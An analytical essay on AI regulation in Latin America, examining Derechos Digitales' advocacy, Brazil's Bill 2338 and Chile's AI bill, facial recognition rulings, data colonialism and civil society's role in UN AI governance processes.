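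Chatham House reports that groups that want a ban also point to the region's military dictatorships. Two plaintiffs asked how many more people would have disappeared if Argentina's last dictatorship had had such cameras. The appeal court dismissed the comparison as hypothetical, on the grounds that an undemocratic government could abuse any policy. That argument is weaker for surveillance than for most policies, because the cameras and databases remain in place when the government changes.

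The system was still suspended at the end of 2025, while several provinces were introducing similar ones, according to Brodersen's *Reconocimiento facial* (2025). By then Javier Milei, who had shared extracts from Gallardo's ruling as a deputy in 2022, was president. Amnesty International found that his security ministry had bought a licence for Clearview AI, a facial recognition service known for collecting biometric data on a massive scale, and that the government had adopted a protocol for identifying faces in recorded images. The Buenos Aires ruling concerned that city's live cameras and doesn't cover the licence or the protocol.

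### What Derechos Digitales asked of Brazil's Senate

In 2022 Brazil's Senate asked a Commission of Jurists to write a single text to replace three earlier AI bills. On 10 June, Venturini emailed the commission a submission by Derechos Digitales (2022), which lists Venturini and Souza as contacts.

It mainly criticised the three bills for setting out principles, such as voluntary ethics, without enforceable duties. It argued that the law should make the protection of fundamental rights a condition for developing and using AI. On policing, it said the law could either leave certain systems out of its scope or set specific limits on them, but that a general law that ignored facial recognition might legitimise the technology. Before writing any rules for policing, it said, the commission should add members, take more time and consult the public again.

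The submission overstated one example when it said that Chile's child alert score excluded wealthy families by design. The original case study found only that the model was worse at detecting risk in their homes.

The commission finished its draft in December 2022, and the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced it as Bill 2338 in May 2023. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, which must also approve the bill, had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

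| Subject | Request in 2022 | Bill 2338 as passed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Rights of affected people | Explanations for citizens and access to collective lawsuits | Explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk systems |
| Risk classes | Specific duties to prevent harm, in place of a general mention of risk management | A banned class and a high-risk class with heavier duties |
| Impact assessment | Compulsory at least for projects with state support, with public participation | Compulsory for high-risk systems |
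| Bans | A ban on types of AI that violate fundamental rights | Several bans, including live facial recognition in public, with exceptions |
| Trade secrets | No secrecy that prevents an audit | Published assessment results, with trade secrets protected |
| Supervision | Regular monitoring and human oversight, with no particular regulator named | A national system led by the data protection authority |

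The bill takes a risk-based approach, imposing heavier duties or a ban on uses of AI that lawmakers judge more dangerous. It includes much of what Derechos Digitales asked for. For high-risk systems, it would largely restore the right to a human reviewer that a presidential veto removed from Brazil's data protection law. Derechos Digitales also wanted an impact assessment for every project the state backs. The bill would require assessments only for high-risk systems, which exempts lower-risk government projects, but the requirement would also apply to private companies with no state support.

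The largest gap is in the exceptions to the facial recognition ban. Police could use live recognition with a judge's permission in a criminal investigation, to find victims and missing people, and when a fairly serious crime is in progress. They could also use it to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants, which is almost exactly what the Buenos Aires system did. This last exception limits whom the police may look for, but they have to scan everyone to find that person, so a city could run its cameras all day and stay within the law. The bill does require such uses to be strictly necessary and an official to review each match, but much would depend on how strictly Brazilian judges applied those requirements.

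### Chile's bill and the European model

Chile's government introduced its own AI bill in May 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies passed it in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. The bill also sorts systems by risk. It bans uses such as social scoring. It also bans live biometric identification in public places, with an exception for law enforcement, so it leaves open the same question as Brazil's bill. The new data protection agency would supervise the law.

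The Chilean bill falls furthest short of the 2022 requests to Brazil by letting companies and public bodies classify their own systems. An agency would have a reason to choose a mild label, and Chilean officials have already described a predictive score for children as a "targeting" instrument.

Both bills borrow their structure from the European Union's AI Act. *Latin America facing artificial intelligence: mapping of regulatory initiatives in the region*, by Derechos Digitales, maps such proposals. Venturini writes in the EFF collection that Latin America should decide how it wants AI to develop in light of its own "territory, history, context" and social demands, and that states' existing human rights obligations apply whether or not a country passes a law on AI.

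The organisation has not rejected European law as a model, though. In its 2022 submission, it criticised the Brazilian bills for lagging behind the European draft, which it said treated facial recognition as an unacceptable risk. The EU law adopted in 2024 is less strict than that description. It lets police use live facial recognition to find victims, prevent imminent attacks and locate people suspected of certain serious crimes. Police need prior authorisation except in urgent cases.

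Brazil's exception for arrest warrants is wider still, since it isn't limited to serious crimes, so copying the European rule exactly would have protected Brazilians better than the Senate's version does. There is also a case for stricter limits than Europe's, because an exception that works under a strong regulator may be much easier to abuse without one. Venturini and Garay describe a region with weak data protection rules, poor control of public spending and a history of authoritarian government.

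### Would strict rules hold back local innovation?

Critics of strict AI laws argue that such laws would hurt local companies most. Google can pay for lawyers and impact assessments with a tiny share of its revenue, while a start-up in Recife or Valparaíso may have to choose between paying for an assessment and hiring another engineer. Latin America already imports most of its AI, and expensive rules could make that dependence permanent.

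Derechos Digitales accepted in its submission that the concern was legitimate, especially in an economic crisis and in a country that relies on exporting raw materials. It replied that innovation is worth supporting when it improves people's lives, and that under Brazil's constitution the economy's purpose is to ensure a dignified existence for all. That explains why growth can't be the only goal, but it doesn't reduce the start-up's costs.

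The practical part of the answer is better. The organisation wanted compulsory assessments at least where the state funds, buys or otherwise supports a system, and would accept incentives elsewhere. A company that takes public money can reasonably expect conditions, and the state can include the cost of an assessment in the contract. Both bills also provide for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

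The objection has little force for facial recognition. Venturini and Garay found that the local companies involved generally did not develop the software, and that some specialised in reselling foreign systems. A ban on live recognition in public places would take business from those resellers but would destroy little Latin American research. The objection is stronger for areas such as recruitment or credit scoring, where a small local developer could fall into the high-risk class without a public contract to cover the cost of an assessment. Derechos Digitales did not estimate that cost.

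## Voluntary ethics principles, binding rights and the Global South in AI governance

Three kinds of norms apply to a government's use of AI, and they differ most in what a person can do when something goes wrong. For example, a police camera in a Latin American city might misidentify a woman as a fugitive, and officers might hold her for a week.

The woman could quote voluntary ethics principles to a journalist or a minister, but she couldn't sue under them. The main examples are the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI and the 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. UNESCO's 193 member states agreed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance.

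A human rights treaty lets a person bring a case against the state. The American Convention on Human Rights protects personal liberty and private life, and someone whose national courts fail to protect these rights can petition the Inter-American Commission. An AI statute, such as the European Union's AI Act, sets out detailed duties in advance and gives regulators the power to enforce them. A company that uses a banned system in the EU risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

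The four countries in the 2021 comparison had all endorsed the OECD principles, yet their protections differed widely. Uruguay, for example, had an established data protection authority, while Chile had none. A government's endorsement is therefore weak evidence of how well it protects people. The comparison doesn't show that the principles had no effect, because laws take years to change and Chile opened the tender for its child risk score before the OECD had adopted them. The American Convention, a treaty all four countries have ratified, didn't even out their protections either. The advantage of a treaty over voluntary principles is that somebody can take the state to court over it.

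### Existing duties and new technology

Venturini's contribution to the EFF collection contains the main argument for relying on rights. Latin American states have already accepted duties to respect and guarantee human rights. New technology doesn't alter those duties, so they apply to government AI "regardless of the existence or not of specific rules". Venturini credits the point to an EFF report and endorses it on behalf of Derechos Digitales. Venturini leaves implicit that the duties concern what happens to people, not which tools officials use. If that is right, a government can't excuse a harmful system by pointing out that Congress hasn't passed an AI law, and a new AI law can't authorise what the convention forbids.

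An engineer could fairly complain that this doesn't help them build a system. The convention forbids "arbitrary or abusive interference" with private life but doesn't specify how many false alerts a face-matching program may produce or which measure of fairness it should meet.

Part of the answer is that many of the worst faults in the region's systems weren't engineering problems. For example, people can see that a risk score lacks a clear legal basis without setting an error threshold. Courts also make general duties more specific over time. In a chapter of Venturini, Lara and colleagues' *Latin America in a Glimpse* (2025), Venturini describes an Inter-American Court ruling on the Colombian government's illegal spying on activists. The court held that data protection principles also apply to intelligence work, although the American Convention on Human Rights dates from 1969 and doesn't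 mention personal data.

But engineers need guidance before harm occurs, and courts usually rule afterwards. The Buenos Aires cameras case depended largely on a local law that required particular oversight bodies, so it is better evidence for detailed rules than for general rights. Venturini seems to accept the need for more detail. In the written *Statement by Derechos Digitales at UN Global Digital Compact*, Venturini (2023) asked for human rights impact assessments and audits, which the convention doesn't spell out.

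Treaties also bind companies only indirectly, though a state can pass some of its duties on to them through contracts. Brazil, for example, could have written limits on data use into its agreement with Microsoft. This works only while the company wants something from the state. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, signed the American Convention but never ratified it, so the treaty doesn't oblige the US government to control them.

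Venturini's argument is therefore strong against governments but much weaker against companies. She writes that existing human rights rules can offer clues to the difficulties of regulating AI, and she rightly doesn't claim that her argument makes AI statutes unnecessary.

Some legal scholars distrust international law itself. In *TWAILing AI Governance*, Mudeyi and Effoduh (2025) draw on Third World Approaches to International Law, a school that sees international law as a means of sustaining global hierarchies. They warn that the Global South may remain technologically dependent without a "decolonial" approach to AI policy. Venturini's account of trade treaties, described below, partly supports the school's view of international law. That view fits the Inter-American Court less well, since the states that accept the court's jurisdiction are all in Latin America and the Caribbean.

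### The Rio workshop and its foreword

In August 2024 Derechos Digitales and three research networks brought academics and activists to the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro for three days of discussion on AI. Mendes (2024) summarised the discussions in *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, and Social Justice*. Venturini edited the report and co-signed its foreword with Fernanda Bruno, a professor at the university, and Paola Ricaurte, a professor at the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico.

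Bruno, Venturini and Ricaurte describe AI as a set of techniques for finding statistical patterns and predicting behaviour, and see little in it that is either "intelligent" or "artificial". This suits the scoring systems in the 2021 comparison better than it suits current general-purpose models, which also write text and software. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on the definition. AI systems, they write, need:

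- data to train the models, often including personal data
- large numbers of workers to classify and filter that data
- the models that make the calculations
- minerals, energy and water
- public infrastructure such as power grids, roads and telecommunications

They conclude that AI governance must cover mining and working conditions as well as the effects of the technology and the role of technology companies. Some of the mining takes place in nature reserves or on land sacred to indigenous peoples, and many of the workers are women and migrants in precarious jobs.

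The list is accurate, but it doesn't by itself support the conclusion. Cars depend on steel, but road safety law doesn't regulate iron mines. Environmental and labour laws can deal with many of these problems whether or not the product is AI. Venturini's 2025 chapter gives an example from another part of the digital economy. After couriers organised strikes in several countries in 2020, four countries passed laws on platform work without needing an AI statute: Chile in 2022, Mexico in 2024, and Uruguay and Colombia in 2025.

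The foreword is more convincing as advice to governments than as a plan for one enormous law. A ministry that tries to attract data centres as part of its AI strategy should have to establish where the water will come from, whichever law contains the rule. Venturini's chapter mentions communities already resisting data centres in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay.

Derechos Digitales also wants AI policy to concentrate on present harms. Its column *Ni destructora ni salvadora, lo que hay en medio del mito* (2026), by Nicole Solano Chavarría, argues that companies' stories of an all-powerful machine help them attract investment and avoid responsibility. That may be true of some companies, but it doesn't show that the dangers are imaginary. The column links to a news report about a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, an AI company, over the belief that AI could kill people before 2030.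 Someone who resigns over that belief is probably not trying to help the company raise money.

### What other participants said

The rest of the workshop report contains a wider range of views, which can't be attributed to Venturini. Nicolás Grossman and Gloria Guerrero presented the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares governments' commitments and the work of companies, universities and civil society across 19 subjects. The index covers 138 countries and jurisdictions according to their prologue, but 136 according to the list of results.

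About 39% of the countries had a national AI policy or strategy. Only 43 had impact assessments, and 24 had policies on gender equality in AI. Thirty-three had policies on AI and work, only seven of which had the force of law. The countries scored highest on international cooperation. Making international commitments is usually easier for governments than enforcing rights at home.

Some participants doubted that an index was the right tool because they thought it could oversimplify complicated problems and that global measures might miss local conditions. The index's own results give these doubts some support. Chile was among the three best-rated countries in Latin America, along with Brazil and Uruguay, even though its child risk score had run for years on a doubtful legal basis. An index of national policies can be accurate without providing any information about a particular system. The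 Global Center on AI Governance, which runs the index, planned a second edition for July 2026.

UNESCO has its own "readiness assessment", which measures how well prepared a country is to use AI ethically. Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO told the workshop that monitoring what countries do had been one of the greatest challenges for international bodies. Chile was given as an example of a country that had carried out the assessment with several public agencies and consulted stakeholders, but it emerged in the discussion that civil society had not been consulted.

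Mendes reports a concern, without attributing it to anyone by name, that overregulation could hold back innovation. Yet the groups also recommended regulation based on levels of risk and on prevention, especially for predictive systems. These positions are compatible if the heavy duties apply only to the more dangerous uses.

### Data colonialism and feminist alternatives

Critics use the term "data colonialism" for the way companies take data from poorer countries, much as colonial powers took raw materials. In the 2025 chapter, Venturini describes a cycle in which foreign companies get data from Latin America, learn from it, and may then sell new services back to the region. She calls this exploitation and wants governments to break up the monopolies and support other kinds of technology at home.

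Trade rules are an important part of the explanation. Venturini writes that the United States pressured Brazil in the 1980s over supposed barriers to its technology and pharmaceutical companies. In 1998, members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Later trade negotiations included proposals to limit governments' power to restrict the movement of data across borders or demand access to source code. Source code clauses matter for rights as well as industry, since Buenos Aires had no access to the code of the system it used on its residents.

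The history is less one-sided than the chapter suggests. Brazil did have barriers, including a 1984 law that reserved much of its computer market for Brazilian firms. The chapter also overstates the 2024 profits of Google, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft. Its figure of over US$1.5 trillion is more than three times their actual profits and closer to their combined revenue.

The comparison with raw materials has limits too. Chile can sell a tonne of copper only once, but Brazil would still have its employment records after sharing figures from them with a foreign company. Brazil's disadvantage is that it may lack the computing power, staff and companies to use those records. This supports Venturini's call for investment in local technology more than it supports keeping data in the country.

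Venturini made a related argument with María Paz Canales in Bot Populi's *A Feminist Lead Towards an Alternative Digital Future for Latin America*. They contend that states "mistake data for bodies" when they treat records as a complete account of the people who need help. In their best example, which comes from their colleague Juliana Guerra, complaints of domestic violence fell in several countries early in the pandemic, and governments including those of Colombia and Chile at first misread the figures. Violence had probably not fallen, but many victims were shut in with their attackers and had no safe way to report them.

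Venturini and Canales go too far when they write that collecting data on people to fit them into existing priorities makes them as invisible as collecting none. A family missing from a welfare register may get no money, and without data on sex or race nobody can measure whether a system discriminates. They still see a place for data, but they want the people it describes to have a say in what officials collect and how they use it.

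The essay also connects government dependence on foreign companies with platforms' power over speech. Google removed Lunar, an app about menstrual health, from its store under a policy on sexual content, although the policy exempted educational material. Brazilian universities had replaced national infrastructure with corporate cloud services. In contrast, Venturini and Canales point to feminist groups that run their own infrastructure and write guides to online safety.

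El Salto's *Contra la lógica de Silicon Valley, inteligencia artificial feminista* (2026) covers one example in AI, a Latin American feminist research network, and presents its work as proof that communities can develop tools for themselves. But Venturini and Lara told APC that many of the region's initiatives struggle to remain sustainable, and a community tool with two years of funding cannot replace a commercial cloud service.

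### Representation and the UN processes

In the same interview, Venturini and Lara object to the idea that Latin America mainly consumes technology. They say the region also makes it, and its civil society leads in analysing the effects of AI and data colonialism. Yet representation in the forums where countries make decisions "remains unequal".

Venturini and Lucía Camacho, also of Derechos Digitales, examined those forums at the Rio workshop. According to Mendes' report, many are formally open to civil society, but it is unclear how groups can influence the result. Travel costs and language keep activists away, large companies and governments dominate the discussions, and some negotiations are secret. These claims are plausible, though the report gives no figures on attendance or influence. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, argues that inclusion isn't enough and that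 AI governance needs to be restructured.

Derechos Digitales has consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council (APC and Derechos Digitales, 2025), which gives it access to many UN meetings but doesn't guarantee it time to speak. Venturini submitted the May 2023 statement in writing because the session didn't have time for all the scheduled speakers.

That statement concerned the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN member states adopted by consensus in September 2024. Venturini wanted the compact to promote free and safe internet access, measures against gender-based violence online, and tighter control of surveillance technology. She also asked that responses to online violence meet the three-part test so they wouldn't weaken other rights.

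The compact isn't legally binding, so Venturini was asking for rights to go into another voluntary text. Such a text can still be useful. In March 2026, Paloma Lara Castro, the organisation's public policy director, cited paragraph 55 of the compact to argue that international cooperation on AI must rest on human rights law (Lara Castro, 2026, *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

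The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue, a forum on AI, in 2025. Before its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, Derechos Digitales pressed for a broader agenda. Its three priorities, set out in *Intervention at UNESCO on AI Governance* (2026), were better representation of the Global South, rigorous oversight based on human rights, and attention to the environmental and labour effects of AI. The last closely follows the Rio foreword. Derechos Digitales also co-wrote a submission, published by Global Partners Digital (2026), that asked for a focused agenda and close links with existing UN work.

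After the meeting, five civil society coalitions were still making recommendations for more inclusive dialogues, according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). Derechos Digitales (2026) announced that Venturini would take part in a 4 November session in Fortaleza, Brazil, on how the region could influence the UN dialogue and the international AI summits.

### Would more seats for governments protect rights?

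Southern governments can press for fairer trade terms, AI that works in their languages, and a share of the profits from their minerals. Others are unlikely to defend these interests for them, so the subjects may not reach the agenda if Southern governments are absent.

However, a government that scores children or keeps its facial recognition cameras secret has little reason to ask in Geneva for strict limits that would protect people from its own use of such systems. Giving such governments a larger role could even weaken the rules, if they used it to demand broad exceptions for the police.

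The UN cybercrime convention of 2024 suggests the danger is real. The General Assembly adopted the treaty, and every member state has a vote there, with countries of the Global South in the majority. In her 2025 chapter, Venturini criticises the convention for allowing states to criminalise everyday behaviour online and for expanding their surveillance powers. Equal votes didn't prevent these provisions, though the South isn't solely responsible for them, because Northern governments also negotiated the treaty.

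Derechos Digitales wants civil society and affected communities to take part in AI governance alongside governments. It directs much of its work at governments in the region. On 1 December 2026, Venturini spoke at an anti-corruption conference in the Dominican Republic about the difficulty of auditing public AI systems, including barriers to information (Derechos Digitales, 2026).

Nobody elected these organisations either, and some of them, including Derechos Digitales, have done their AI research with foreign money. They can't claim to speak for Latin Americans as an elected government can, but they provide information that governments often withhold. The regional survey of facial recognition depended on researchers from such groups, and a diplomat from one of the countries it covered would have had little reason to volunteer the same information.
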